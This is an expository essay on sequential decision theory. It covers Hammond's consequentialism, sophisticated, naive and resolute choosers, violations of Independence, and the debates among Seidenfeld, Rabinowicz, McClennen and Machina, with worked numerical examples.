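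Pruning does little harm in a problem for one person, but in a game it removes branches that matter. To check whether a set of strategies is an equilibrium, we have to ask how the others would respond if one player deviated, and deviations have probability zero in equilibrium. Hammond's paper on non-Archimedean probabilities solves this by giving such branches an infinitesimal probability ε, which is positive but smaller than every positive real number. A plan worth 5 + 3ε is then better than one worth 5 + 2ε, while a plan worth 5.001 is better than both. The derivations of the ranking and Independence still work, since they use only arithmetic that also holds for infinitesimals.

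### Whether the ranking has to be a preference

The ranking is complete because the rule always marks at least one move as acceptable. Hammond doesn't think this is a strong assumption. He quotes Arrow's remark that "Abstention from a decision cannot exist", and adds that if the agent can abstain, abstaining is one of her options.

An agent may have to choose between two options, however, without preferring either or finding them equally good. Hammond gives an example of what the theorem implies for such agents. Suppose a committee acts for two people, who rank four possible results as follows.

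| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | b | d | a | c |
| Second person | a | c | b | d |

The committee ranks one result above another only if both people do. So it ranks a above c and b above d, and has no preference between any other two results. If it chooses from all four at once, it rejects c and d and accepts a and b.

Now suppose that the committee first chooses between two nodes, one offering a or d and the other b or c. It goes to the first node, intending to take a. There, b is no longer available, and the two people disagree about a and d. If the committee considers only the remaining options, it finds both acceptable and may choose d, which it would have rejected at the start. Its preferences therefore lead to different results in trees with the same attainable prospects.

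The committee could avoid d by remembering why it had ruled d out. Hammond replies that it might then have to remember still earlier options. For example, it may once have passed up a result that both people preferred to a. The tree would then be only part of a larger one, and the committee would need to know how far back to look. It could answer that it looks back to the point where it made its plan. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* studies incomplete preferences in Hammond's trees, and treats naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers separately because they generally behave differently.

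The theorem restricts how an agent with incomplete preferences can behave, but it doesn't show that she should have complete ones. In August 2026 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, summarized Hammond's paper of the same name. A commenter, Anthony, objected that the result only lets us represent an agent's behaviour as if her preferences were complete. He wanted to know whether they should be complete when she compares her options. The poster agreed with his reading of the result.

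The objection seems right. The committee could adopt a complete ranking that satisfies Independence and agrees with both people wherever they agree with each other, and follow it in every tree. It would then satisfy all of Hammond's assumptions. But when it chose a over d, it would be following a policy and need not believe that a is better than d.

### What holds for other ways of choosing

Hammond starts from choices at individual nodes, whereas Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence*, start from whole plans and make much weaker assumptions about how the agent compares them. Given any event and any finite set of gambles, the agent must only be able to pick out a nonempty subset that she considers optimal, and she needs no utilities or probabilities. Her solution to a tree is the set of plans whose gambles are optimal.

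A solution is subtree perfect if its choices within each subtree do not depend on the larger tree. More exactly, at any node an optimal plan can reach, the optimal plans for the whole tree must continue in exactly the ways that would be optimal if the tree began there. Huntley and Troffaes give the example of someone who turns down scones to choose between cake and ice cream later, and plans to have ice cream. If she would not choose ice cream when offered only cake and ice cream, her solution is not subtree perfect.

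They prove that solutions are always subtree perfect if and only if the agent's way of choosing has three properties:

- If two gambles give the same results whenever an event occurs, she does not prefer one to the other given that event.
- Her choices satisfy Arrow's condition, so for each event they follow a complete and transitive ranking.
- Mixing every gamble in a set with the same other gamble, which pays out if some event fails to occur, does not change which members of the set are optimal.

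The last property corresponds to the sure-thing principle. Independence doesn't appear because these trees have no chance nodes with given probabilities. An agent with all three properties reaches equivalent solutions whether it chooses whole plans or chooses moves node by node. So neither Hammond's focus on moves nor his use of probabilities explains why he gets an ordering.

Backward induction doesn't require a complete ranking. Huntley and Troffaes define a version of it that starts from the end of the tree, removes plans that are not optimal in their own subtree, and then chooses among those that remain. In the committee's tree, this removes nothing at the two later nodes, then removes c and d at the first node and correctly leaves a and b. The committee can find its best plans this way, but when it faces a and d, it still has to remember that only a belongs to one of those plans. The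 same happens with point-wise dominance, the rule that one gamble is better than another only if it is at least as good in every state and better in some.

If backward induction always finds an agent's optimal plans, then every optimal plan continues optimally in each subtree it reaches. But a subtree may have other optimal continuations that are not part of any optimal plan. Only an agent who wants to choose at each node without considering earlier parts of the tree needs the complete ranking.

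Huntley and Troffaes also find that Hammond's explanation of consequentialism is slightly stronger than his formal definition. He explains it as the idea that decisions should be valued by their consequences, which implies that two moves with the same consequences are either both acceptable or both unacceptable. His definition requires only that trees with the same attainable consequences lead to the same consequences, so a rule could accept just one of the two moves. The derivations need only the definition, but the argument above against zero-probability branches uses the stronger idea.

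### Why the shape of a tree might matter

Hammond also uses his broad notion of a consequence to reply to critics of consequentialism in ethics. He accepts that this notion makes consequentialism a tautology until we specify which consequences count, and he would rather debate that question.

This reply supports the idea that only consequences matter, but Hammond's axiom also requires that the shape of the tree not matter, as he acknowledges. The philosopher Isaac Levi, who also denies that rational preferences must be complete, criticized this further requirement. An agent at the start of a tree can choose only her first move. She doesn't yet control her later choices and can only predict them. A tree with two choice nodes therefore gives her different options than a single choice among plans does, even if both lead to the same prospects. She could judge each option entirely by its consequences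 and still choose differently in the two problems.

For example, the sophisticated agent knows that she would take the sure million at the later node. Suppose she can either enter our tree or take a prospect worth 0.52 to her. Entering offers BpC, worth 0.55, only if she will carry out the plan to take B. Since she expects to take A, she values entering at 0.50 and takes the other prospect. Hammond counts BpC as attainable because some sequence of permitted moves leads to it, but Levi would say that it isn't an option for her now.

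Hammond relates his axiom to a long tradition in game theory, citing von Neumann and Morgenstern's view that it makes no difference whether a player chooses her moves one at a time or gives a complete strategy to an umpire who carries it out. For a single agent, this is plausible as long as she can rely on herself to do what the umpire would do. If she can't, because her tastes will have changed, Hammond says the apparent decision tree is really a game between two agents.

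But our agent has the same tastes throughout. If that makes her a single agent, her plan is available to her and Levi's distinction is less persuasive, because it is hard to see what except her own decision could stop her from carrying out the plan. This answer creates a problem for Hammond, however, because an agent who can count on herself to take B at the later node, although she would take A if the tree began there, violates subtree consistency. The better our argument that every plan is attainable, the more we need a separate reason why she should reconsider at each node.

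### Starting from regret

Hammond's earlier theorem assumes a behaviour rule and derives preferences from it. In his 2022 paper on prerationality, he starts instead with preferences between pairs of consequences, with a separate set of preferences for each event that might occur, and asks whether any behaviour could fit them. He calls these preferences prerational if some behaviour rule, defined for all finite trees, leads from every node to exactly those attainable prospects that the agent has no reason to regret. When only two prospects are attainable, the preferences determine which one, if either, is regrettable.

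He proves that preferences are prerational if and only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy both Independence and the strengthened sure-thing principle. Our agent's preferences are not prerational, because no rule can avoid regret both at the choice node and in the whole tree. At the choice node, B is regrettable because she prefers A, so any suitable rule must choose A there. The whole tree then leads to ApC, but this is also regrettable because BpC is attainable and she prefers it.

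The new version no longer needs an assumption of subtree consistency. Hammond lets the agent make a new plan at every node and counts only the first move of each plan as her actual behaviour. Her behaviour is therefore consistent by construction, however often she departs from her earlier plans. This is simpler, but it doesn't resolve the earlier disagreement. A resolute agent chooses differently at the same node depending on the tree that led to it, so Hammond's definition of a behaviour rule excludes her. The definition also requires that at least one option in any finite set is not regrettable. An agent who cannot compare two options, and so regrets neither, counts as indifferent between them, so the objection about completeness still applies.

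The appeal to regret is the more important change. Hammond contrasts his view with a proposal by the economist Itzhak Gilboa, who suggested calling behavior irrational if the agent would want to change it after someone explained it to her. On Gilboa's account, different people can reasonably follow different axioms. If our agent understands the two trees and still stands by her choices, his definition gives us no reason to call her irrational. Hammond's definition does not depend on whether she stands by them, since it compares the consequences she could have had at each node. His theorem shows that only preferences satisfying Independence can always pass this comparison. It does not show that a failure at one node is a mistake when the agent accepted it as part of a plan.

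The resulting theory also rules out events with probability zero. If the agent's preferences also satisfy continuity and a form of state independence, they are prerational exactly when she maximizes subjective expected utility and gives every possible state a positive probability. The tree must omit any state she considers impossible. The 2022 paper relaxes another requirement by allowing some consequences to be possible only in certain states. This is useful for decisions about fatal accidents, where some outcomes are possible only if the agent survives.

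### Trees too large to foresee

All these results assume that the agent can draw the whole tree. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, considers agents who cannot. A chess player can follow only a few of the possible continuations to the end of the game, so she must cut the tree short. Hammond replaces each missing part with a number, the player's subjective estimate of its eventual value. She can then choose the move with the highest expected value as before. Chess programs that use Monte Carlo tree search evaluate positions in a similar way.

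The tree may also grow in ways she did not foresee, which Hammond calls enlivening. In one of his examples, an agency is considering whether to deepen a village well. It first compares the cost of drilling with the benefits of more water, including the effects on local prices. It then notices that the deeper well might lower the water table under neighbouring villages. It must now decide whether to pay for a geological survey, a decision that was not in its original tree.

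Hammond has such an agent follow a procedure instead of choosing a single plan. After each decision, she keeps only the part of her decision tree that is still relevant, adds whatever she has since learned or worked out, and chooses the best move in the enriched tree. She need not wait for a surprise to enrich it. For example, a chess player can look more closely at the critical continuations before her first move, and the agency can order its survey before it drills.

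Under this approach, expected utility no longer requires the agent to list every consequence in advance, but her choices are only as good as her estimates of what she has left out. Hammond warns that if her model omits an important possibility, maximizing expected utility within it can lead to disaster.

It also gives her a good reason to abandon some plans. The agency should reconsider the well when it learns about the neighbouring villages, because it made its plan without taking them into account. Our agent has no such reason to give up the coin toss, since she knew the whole tree when she planned it.

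## Myopic, naive and sophisticated choosers

Our agent's conflict comes at her last choice. If she also has a choice before the first chance event, it matters what she expects to do at the last one. Agents with the same preferences can then end up with different prospects, because some foresee their own behaviour and others don't.

### From changing tastes to risk

Economists first studied this kind of conflict in problems without risk. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a consumer who plans her spending over time. If each extra day of delay reduces a pleasure's value by the same proportion, she never wants to revise her plan. But if a day's delay matters more to her when it starts today than when it starts in a month, she will plan to be patient next month and then be impatient when the month comes, even though nothing unexpected has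 happened.

A consumer who overlooks this will keep making plans and dropping them. One who notices it can try to bind herself in advance. If she can't, Strotz advises her to choose "the best plan among those that he will actually follow", a strategy he called consistent planning.

In 1976, twelve years before his theorem, Hammond extended the analysis beyond consumption and named the strategy "sophisticated". In his main example, as Lotito describes it, a person is deciding whether to try an addictive drug. He would most like to take it for a while and then stop, and he would rather never start than become an addict. But once he has started, he will be addicted and will prefer to go on. He never starts if he foresees this, but if he ignores it, he starts with the intention of stopping and becomes an addict, the outcome he originally ranked last.

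The would-be addict's tastes change, whereas our agent's stay the same. What the two have in common is that a plan which looks best at the start requires a later choice that the agent will not want to make. We can distinguish three ways of approaching such a tree:

- A myopic chooser treats each choice as if it were the only one she would ever make.
- A naive chooser picks the best plan at each node, without asking whether she will carry it out.
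- A sophisticated chooser predicts her later choices and picks the best option given those predictions.

The naive chooser can look far ahead in the decision tree, although Strotz and McClennen both call her "myopic". She considers every later choice and is wrong only about what she will do when she reaches it.

### Paying to remove an option

Suppose our agent holds a ticket. With probability 1/3 it is worthless, which is C. Otherwise it entitles her to B, the coin toss for $3M, but she may swap B for A, the sure million. This is the same decision tree as before. Now suppose that at the start she can pay a small fee to give up the right to swap, which commits her to B if the ticket is not worthless.

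Let the fee lower the utility of every final outcome by 0.02. Under Gul's rule, lowering the utility of every outcome by the same amount lowers the value of the prospect by that amount, so paying is worth 0.55 − 0.02 = 0.53. The table gives her utility in each of the three equally likely states.

| What she does | Ticket worthless | Ticket good, coin lands heads | Ticket good, coin lands tails | Value at the start |
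|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines and keeps B | 0 | 2.75 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Pays, so B is fixed | −0.02 | 2.73 | −0.02 | 0.53 |
| Declines and swaps to A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

The naive chooser compares all three rows and declines to pay for B because she can keep it for nothing. If the ticket is good, she then prefers A and swaps. Together, these choices give her the prospect in the last row, which she ranked lowest.

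The sophisticated chooser uses backward induction. She starts with the last choice in the tree and works out what she would do there. Since she would take A, she rules out the plan to decline and keep B. She then moves back to the first choice, compares the remaining options, 0.53 for paying and 0.50 for declining, and pays. In a longer tree she would repeat this at every choice node back to the beginning.

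She has done better than the naive chooser by the standard they both started with. But the first two rows of the table differ only in the fee, so she ends up 0.02 worse off than if she had declined and kept B, which she was free to do. This is true however the ticket and the coin turn out.

The myopic chooser behaves like the naive one here. Her ticket is already for B, so she sees no point in paying to keep it. The two would behave differently if the ticket were for A, with a free right to swap to B later, and the fee changed it to B now. The myopic chooser ignores the later swap, compares 0.53 with 0.50, and pays. The naive chooser declines because she plans to make the free swap later, but then doesn't make it. The myopic chooser therefore ends up with the better prospect, though only because of how the ticket is worded.

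Naive choice can also lead to a sure loss. Rabinowicz (1995), in *Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet*, describes a tree in which the agent can collect a small bonus if she settles for the safer option at the start. In our example, a bonus of 0.02 for settling on A would raise its value to 0.52. The naive chooser turns it down because she expects to get 0.55, and then takes A anyway, without the bonus. The sophisticated chooser knows that she will take A in any case, so she accepts the bonus.

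### The case for sophistication

A sophisticated chooser seems to have a good answer to the complaint about the fee. Rabinowicz replies on her behalf that one plan's advantage over another in every state matters only if the agent can carry out the better plan. If our agent kept the right to swap, she would use it, so keeping B without paying the fee was never a real possibility for her, and she has no reason to regret passing it up.

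This is why she keeps separability and gives up normal-form/extensive-form coincidence. If a machine would carry out whichever row of the table she picked, she would pick the first.

If she pays, she will still regret it whichever way the first chance event goes. If the ticket is worthless, she wishes she had kept the fee. If it is good, she has B minus the fee when she would rather have A. Rabinowicz discusses a similar case and finds it embarrassing but perhaps tolerable, since the regret need not last. If the coin then lands heads, she has $3M minus the fee, and she knows that if she hadn't paid, she would have swapped and got only $1M.

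Backward induction may also be unreasonable in some cases. It assumes that the agent will keep trusting her own rationality at every node, including nodes she could reach only by choosing irrationally. Rabinowicz points out that this becomes a problem only in trees longer than these.

Edi Karni and Zvi Safra developed sophisticated choice for preferences that violate Independence, and used it to analyse auctions with rising bids and decisions about when to stop a search. According to Lotito, they represent the decision maker as a group of agents, one at each choice node, who play a game with each other. The solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which means that from every node onward, each agent's strategy is a best response to the others'. In our tree, the agent at the later node will take A, so the agent at the start pays to stop her. Karni and Safra regard a plan to keep B without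 paying as self-deceiving.

A further difficulty with treating one person as several players is that the players can reach an equilibrium that is bad for all of them. Valentino Dardanoni constructed a case in which all of the agent's "selves" would have preferred the result of naive choice. Treating our agent as several players is also strange, because the agent wants the same things at every node.

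### Sophistication without several selves

Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, shows that the extra players are unnecessary. Whether an agent is sophisticated seems to depend on her beliefs about her future choices, and nobody can observe those beliefs. Siniscalchi infers them from how the agent ranks whole decision trees at the start.

Suppose the ticket comes in three versions. If the ticket is good, the first version allows only B, the second allows only A, and the third lets the agent choose between them. A sophisticated agent values the first at 0.55 and the other two at 0.50. She would pay to exchange the third ticket for the first, so she doesn't dislike B, but adding the option of B to a ticket that already allows A doesn't raise its value to her. The only sensible explanation is that she expects to take A. A naive agent would value the third ticket at 0.55.

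Siniscalchi generalizes this idea in three axioms about rankings of trees:

- Sophistication: if the agent will strictly prefer some of the options at a later node to all the others there, removing the others makes the tree neither better nor worse.
- Weak commitment: if she will be indifferent between all her options at the next nodes, the tree is as good as one in which she can commit to any of them now.
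- Strategic rationality: removing inferior options from her present choice makes no difference. She is not tempted by them, and she does not value having them for their own sake.

Siniscalchi assumes that she has a complete and transitive ranking of plans at every node. He proves that she both has such a ranking of trees and satisfies the three axioms if and only if she finds every tree exactly as good as the plan that consistent planning selects from it. The result does not restrict her attitude to risk, so it covers expected utility, Gul's rule and many other theories.

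We can work out from her rankings at the start how she will value B later. Suppose we add a sure prize to the ticket that allows only B, so that she can choose between the prize and B if the ticket is good. If the prize has utility 0.90, she still values the ticket at 0.55, because she expects to refuse the prize. If it has utility 0.95, she expects to take it, so she values the ticket at only 0.475. Her valuation drops once the prize's utility exceeds 0.917, which is B's utility to her at the later node.

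This approach also gives clearer answers about policy. Suppose a government had to decide before the first chance event whether to ban the swap. If we treat the agent as several people, we have to ask whose interests count, since the one at the start wants the ban and the one at the later node doesn't. On Siniscalchi's account, a single person ranks the trees and prefers the one with the ban, though she knows she will regret the ban if her ticket turns out to be good. It seems fair to go by her ranking at the start, but this is a judgement about welfare and does not follow from the theorem.

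### Folding back

Analysts often solve decision trees by folding back. They start at the end, replace each gamble with the sure amount the agent likes equally, and evaluate earlier gambles as if these amounts were the prizes. Sarin and Wakker's *Folding Back in Decision Tree Analysis* (1994) proved that this method is compatible with very few kinds of preferences. If an agent folds back and doesn't mind which of two consecutive chance events the analyst draws first, she satisfies Independence.

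Their example is an ice-cream vendor whose profit depends on whether the weather is warm or cold and whether the crowd is big or small. We can draw the weather first and then the crowd, or the crowd first and then the weather, or put all four combinations on a single chance node. Suppose each event is a fifty-fifty chance and the vendor follows Gul's rule with β = 1, so he values a gamble at two-thirds of its worse result plus one-third of its better one. Let his utilities be as follows. (On a cold day he does worse with a big crowd because he has hired a helper he doesn't need.)

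| | Big crowd | Small crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 9 | 6 |
| Cold | 0 | 3 |

The value of the whole problem depends on whether we draw the weather or the crowd first, even though nothing else changes. If we draw the weather first, a warm day is worth 7 and a cold day 1, and the whole problem is worth 3. If we draw the crowd first, a big crowd is worth 3 and a small one 4, and the whole problem is worth 3.33.

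Sarin and Wakker's proof does not use probabilities. Folding back the first tree means that the agent's preferences about what happens on warm days can't depend on what happens on cold days, and folding back the second means the same for big crowds and small ones. A 1968 theorem by the economist W. M. Gorman shows that these overlapping requirements together imply that each of the four combinations contributes separately to the total. This is the sure-thing principle, which takes the place of Independence in the proof.

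Sarin and Wakker think the order of events should not matter in decision analysis, since it only reflects how the analyst chose to represent the problem. If they are right, anyone who violates Independence must stop folding back. This is a serious objection to the stage-by-stage agent described earlier, who applies her weights to one chance event at a time.

It affects the sophisticated chooser less directly, because she doesn't fold back in Sarin and Wakker's sense. She works backwards to predict her choices, but then values each remaining plan by its overall prospect. She gives the vendor's problem the same value however we draw the tree, since it contains no choices between the events. The order of events matters to her only when she has to choose after one chance event instead of before it. But she can't simplify a tree by replacing a gamble at a later node with an equally good sure amount.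 If she replaced B with a prize of utility 0.917, the plan would be worth 0.458 instead of 0.55.

### Refusing free information

An expected-utility maximizer never has a reason to avoid free information, provided that it affects nothing except what she knows. At worst, she can ignore it and act as she would have without it. A sophisticated chooser who violates Independence may not be able to rely on herself to ignore it.

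Suppose our agent has to write "A" or "B" on a form. She can hand it in now, or wait until the organizers tell her, at no charge, whether her ticket is good. If she hands it in now, she will write "B", which gives her a prospect worth 0.55. If she waits, she will write "A" if the news is good, and if it is bad, her answer makes no difference. Waiting is therefore worth 0.50, so she refuses the news and would pay any fee below 0.05 to avoid hearing it.

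Siniscalchi argues that she is really trading information against commitment. If she could hear the news and still be sure of writing "B", it would do her no harm. In an example of Siniscalchi's, information is useful even without commitment, but much less useful than it could be. With numbers filled in, it goes as follows. A hidden ball is red or blue, and the agent wins $100 if she guesses its colour. She can first see a signal, also red or blue. There are two possibilities:

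| Signal and ball | First possibility | Second possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Both red | 80% | 0% |
| Both blue | 0% | 80% |
| Red signal, blue ball | 10% | 10% |
| Blue signal, red ball | 10% | 10% |

She doesn't know which possibility is true or how likely each is, and she judges a plan by the lower of its two expected payoffs. Without the signal, either guess has an expected payoff of $90 under one possibility and $10 under the other, so she values it at $10. The plan to guess whatever the signal shows has an expected payoff of $80 under both, so it is the best plan.

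But suppose she sees a red signal. On the second possibility, the ball is then always blue, so guessing red might be worth nothing, while guessing blue is worth at least $11. She therefore guesses blue, and by the same reasoning she guesses red after a blue signal. A sophisticated agent foresees that she will bet against a signal that is right 80% of the time, and that this will be worth only $20. The signal is therefore worth $70 to her if she can commit to following it and $10 if she can't. She still accepts it, but an agent with other preferences can lose more from being unable to commit than she gains from the information.

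In 2015 R. A. Briggs objected to Buchak's theory on related grounds. Buchak allows rational agents to violate the sure-thing principle, and Briggs argued that such agents can adopt a plan that does worse in every state than some alternative, as our agent does when she pays the fee. Buchak had already defended the refusal of free evidence in 2010. Evidence can mislead someone into giving up an option that would have turned out better, and an agent who cares a great deal about bad results may reasonably give this risk more weight than the chance that the evidence will help her.

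This is a good reply when the agent can't tell in advance whether the evidence will be misleading, but it fits our example less well. The news about the ticket is accurate, and the agent would understand it correctly. Hearing it can cost her $2M, because she would then take the sure million when the coin might have landed heads and paid $3M, but it can also save her from getting nothing. She refuses to hear it because of what she would choose afterward, even though she would then think that choice was right.

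### Seidenfeld's charge of incoherence

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld thinks sophisticated choosers who violate Independence have a deeper problem. *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"* (1988) compares two ways of weakening expected utility theory. One keeps a complete ranking of prospects and gives up Independence. The other, which Isaac Levi favours, keeps Independence and lets some options go unranked. Seidenfeld argued that the first leads to incoherence in sequential choice and that Levi's version of the second does not. The journal published replies by McClennen, who would rather give up Independence, and by Hammond, who according to the *Editors' Note* opposed any weakening of the theory.

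Seidenfeld's test is a principle he calls dynamic substitution. If an acceptable plan includes an option at some choice node, and we replace that option with another the agent likes equally, the plan should still be acceptable. A sophisticated chooser who violates Independence fails this test, as an example adapted from Rabinowicz shows. Suppose that after paying the fee, an agent with a good ticket chooses between B and nothing. She will take B, so paying is worth 0.53 and she pays. Now replace B with a sure sum S of utility 0.917, which she likes as much as B. Paying is then worth only 0.458 − 0.02 = 0.438, so she declines.

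Levi's agents do not have this problem. Roughly, such an agent is undecided between several utility functions and accepts an option if it has the highest expected utility on at least one of them. Two options are equally good for her only if they have the same expected utility on every function. Swapping equally good options within a plan therefore changes none of the plan's expected utilities, so it can't affect whether the plan is acceptable. She can still face other difficulties in decision trees. Hammond's committee, which also left some options unranked, could end up choosing a result it had originally rejected.

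McClennen replied that dynamic substitution begs the question. Anyone who violates Independence already thinks that replacing one prize in a lottery with an equally good one can make the lottery better or worse. Our agent likes B and S equally, but prefers a two-in-three chance of B to a two-in-three chance of S. If substitution can matter when chance decides whether she gets the prize, it is not obvious why it shouldn't matter when she will choose the prize herself.

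Seidenfeld then tried to derive the principle from assumptions that a sophisticated chooser accepts. Suppose two plans differ only in whether the agent picks B or S at a certain node, and a third option is worse than both plans. Since the agent likes B and S equally, she could choose either at that node. Seidenfeld infers that both plans are acceptable at the start. If the agent chooses by a single ranking of plans, the two plans must therefore be equally good.

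The crucial step in the proof concerns what a sophisticated chooser should predict she will do when she is indifferent between her later options. Rabinowicz considers three answers and argues that the proof fails on each.

If she expects to follow her plan unless she has a positive reason to depart from it, she can carry out either plan. Only the plan to take B is acceptable, because it is worth 0.55 and the plan to take S is worth only 0.458. Siniscalchi's axiom of weak commitment resolves ties in the same way.

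If she instead regards B and S as equally likely, she can't count on carrying out either plan. At the start she can decide only to go on and take one or the other, so neither complete plan is acceptable.

She could also count a plan as available if there is a chance she will carry it out. It then seems right to value the plan by what she can expect if she starts on it, which is an even chance of B or S if her ticket is good. Under Gul's rule, both plans are then worth about 0.509, so both are acceptable, as Seidenfeld says. But the value of a plan now depends on which other plans exist. If we remove B from the later node, the value of the plan to take S falls from 0.509 to 0.458. An agent who could have a prospect worth 0.48 instead would then reject the plan to take S, although she accepted it when B was also there. Her choices no longer follow the single ranking of plans that the rest of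 the proof requires.

Rabinowicz's reply is convincing against this proof. Any principle of this kind also seems unlikely to be neutral. Siniscalchi considers a stronger sophistication axiom that lets us remove options from a later node even if the agent is indifferent between them and the ones we keep. Given mild background conditions, this axiom implies the sure-thing principle. So a sophisticated chooser can violate Independence only if she denies that options she will like equally later must be equally good to plan for now. Seidenfeld regards this denial as incoherent, but someone with Allais-type preferences may see it as just another way of describing those preferences.

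Rabinowicz published a rejoinder, *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents*, in 2000. Seidenfeld responded with a construction in which two plans are admissible in the same tree, although the agent strictly prefers one of them. Whether that is a real inconsistency again seems to depend on how the agent should treat her own future indifference.

Even if a sophisticated chooser is coherent, she still pays for B when she could have had it for free. Rabinowicz thinks the right remedy takes more than foresight. He defends what he calls wise choice, in which the agent predicts her later decisions but can also, to some extent, adapt her preferences to a plan she has already adopted.

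## Resolute choice in McClennen and Machina

The sophisticated chooser pays to give up the right to swap because she expects to use it. If she could count on herself to keep the coin toss, she could have the same gamble without the fee. McClennen and Machina both describe agents who can count on themselves in this way. These agents keep their preferences over prospects but drop separability, the condition that a choice at a node depends only on what still lies ahead.

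### McClennen's procedure

A resolute chooser first works out the prospect of every plan the tree allows, including plans she would later be tempted to abandon. She ranks the plans by these prospects, as if she were choosing once and for all, then adopts the best one and follows it at each later node. In the tree with the fee, the best plan is to keep B for free, so she declines to pay, and if her ticket is good, she keeps B.

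Dynamic consistency requires an agent's plan and her later choices to match, but it does not specify which should adapt to the other. A sophisticated chooser adapts her plan to the choices she expects to make, whereas a resolute chooser adopts a plan and then chooses in accordance with it.

Resolute choice can be demanding. In Hammond's example of the addictive drug, a resolute person would take the drug for a while and then stop as planned, although by then he would prefer to continue. A procedure for choosing plans gives him no reason to think he will stop. McClennen therefore also needs to explain when a person can be resolute, and his explanation is part of his argument that resoluteness is rational.

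### The pragmatic argument

McClennen takes from Hume the idea that a rational agent chooses means sufficient to her ends. On this view, a principle is a requirement of rationality only if agents who violate it pursue their aims less effectively. He then compares how well different kinds of agents do. In the tree with the fee, the resolute agent gets the same gamble as the sophisticated agent without paying the fee, so she does better in every state.

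The resolute agent's plan is also worth more at the start than the sophisticated agent's. Once the ticket proves good, her later self has B, worth 0.917, while the sophisticated agent's later self has B minus the fee, worth 0.897. McClennen thinks of an agent as a series of selves, and he calls it intrapersonal optimality when, as here, both the earlier and the later self gain from resoluteness. According to Lotito, he thinks a person can plausibly carry out a resolute plan when failing to be resolute would leave both selves worse off.

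By this standard, the sophisticated agent, who satisfies separability, pursues her ends less effectively than the resolute agent, who violates it. McClennen therefore concludes that violating separability is not irrational.

However, the argument depends on what the sophisticated agent would do instead. If the fee were above 0.05, she would not pay it, and she would swap to A if her ticket proved good. Her later self would then have a sure million, worth 1, while the resolute agent's later self would have B, worth 0.917. The same is true in the original tree, which offers no way to fix B. The earlier self still gains from resoluteness in these cases, but the later self loses 0.083. So McClennen's condition holds only where the sophisticated agent could and would pay to fix B.

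Even in the tree with the fee, the resolute agent can take A when she reaches the node. If she keeps B, her later self does better than she would have under sophistication, but not better than she would by taking A now. Whether she should keep B at that point is a separate question.

Lotito extends the idea to games between different people. Two players take turns over three moves, with the first player making the first and third. At each move, the player can stop the game or let it continue. The players' preferences are as follows.

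| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player | Stop at move 3 | Never stop | Stop at move 1 | Stop at move 2 |
| Second player | Never stop | Stop at move 1 | Stop at move 2 | Stop at move 3 |

Sophisticated players reason backwards. The first player would stop at move 3, so the second player would stop at move 2, so the first player stops immediately. Both players prefer the outcome where nobody stops to this one. Resolute players reach that outcome, though on the last move the first player must pass up an outcome that is better for them.

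But the players may disagree about which improvement to aim for. Suppose the second player instead most prefers never stopping, followed by stopping at move 2, then move 3, then move 1. Sophisticated players still stop immediately. Both would rather never stop or stop at move 3 than stop immediately, but the first player prefers stopping at move 3 and the second prefers never stopping. Lotito suggests that resolute choice then requires bargaining as well as a shared wish to do better. A single person's earlier and later selves could have the same disagreement, and intrapersonal optimality alone would not settle it.

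### Machina's rule

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, reaches the same behaviour by a different route. Suppose the agent had probability p of reaching a node, and let Z be the prospect she would have faced on the other branches. Under his rule, her preferences at the node are:

X ≻ Y at the node if and only if XpZ ≻ YpZ at the start.

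She still considers the whole original prospect, including the part that can no longer happen. In our example, p is 2/3 and Z is nothing. At the node she compares ApC, worth 0.50, with BpC, worth 0.55, so she wants to keep B.

The rule makes her dynamically consistent whatever her attitude to risk. Two plans that differ only in what she does at this node have prospects of the form XpZ and YpZ. At the node, she ranks X and Y as she ranked these plans at the start, so she can't find a better way to continue her best plan.

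Separability fails because Z can affect her choice. The next table keeps p at 2/3 and uses Gul's rule with the same utilities as before, but changes what she would have won with a bad ticket.

| Prize for a bad ticket | Value of the plan to take A | Value of the plan to take B | Choice at the node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.55 | B |
| $1M | 1 | 0.938 | A |
| $3M | 1.35 | 1.375 | B |

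With a prize of $1M for a bad ticket, the plan to take A guarantees a million, so she gives up certainty if she plans to take B instead. With either of the other prizes, neither plan has a certain outcome. Her choice also depends on the probability of the branch. If a bad ticket wins nothing, she keeps B only if her chance of a good ticket was below 6/7. Above that, the plan to take A is close enough to certain that she prefers it. For an expected-utility maximizer, Z adds the same amount to the expected utility of both plans, so neither Z nor p changes her choice.

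According to Lotito, Machina holds that a past risk is gone in the sense that the agent has consumed it, but that it can still matter to her. Someone who had pasta for lunch may want something else for dinner, although the pasta is gone. In the same way, our agent has already borne a one-in-three risk of getting nothing, and this may affect what further risks she wants to take.

Lotito considers the two approaches substantially equivalent, and Machina lists resolute choice among the antecedents of his own approach. Both lead to the same choices along an adopted plan, but for different reasons. Machina's agent prefers B when she reaches the node, so she needs no resolve. McClennen's agent may still be tempted by the sure million there, but she sticks with B because it is part of the plan she adopted.

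The two agents also behave differently if they learn about the whole problem only after reaching the node. They made no plan, but they did run a one-in-three risk of getting nothing. Machina's agent still chooses B because of that risk, while McClennen's agent has no plan to follow and chooses A. Machina's rule also gives its agent preferences at nodes she reached by mistake, where she may have no plan either. But she must know how likely every earlier event was and what would have followed it. If another branch contains choices, Z depends on what she had planned to do there.

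### The mother's coin

Machina's best-known example is about fairness. A mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent between giving it to Abigail and giving it to Benjamin, but she would rather toss a fair coin than do either. This violates Independence, which implies that a mixture of two equally good results is no better than having one of them for sure.

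After the coin favours Abigail, Benjamin reminds his mother that she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again. If she considered only what could still happen, she would have to agree, and the losing child could make the same request after each toss, so she would never hand over the treat. In Machina's telling, she refuses because Benjamin has already had his chance.

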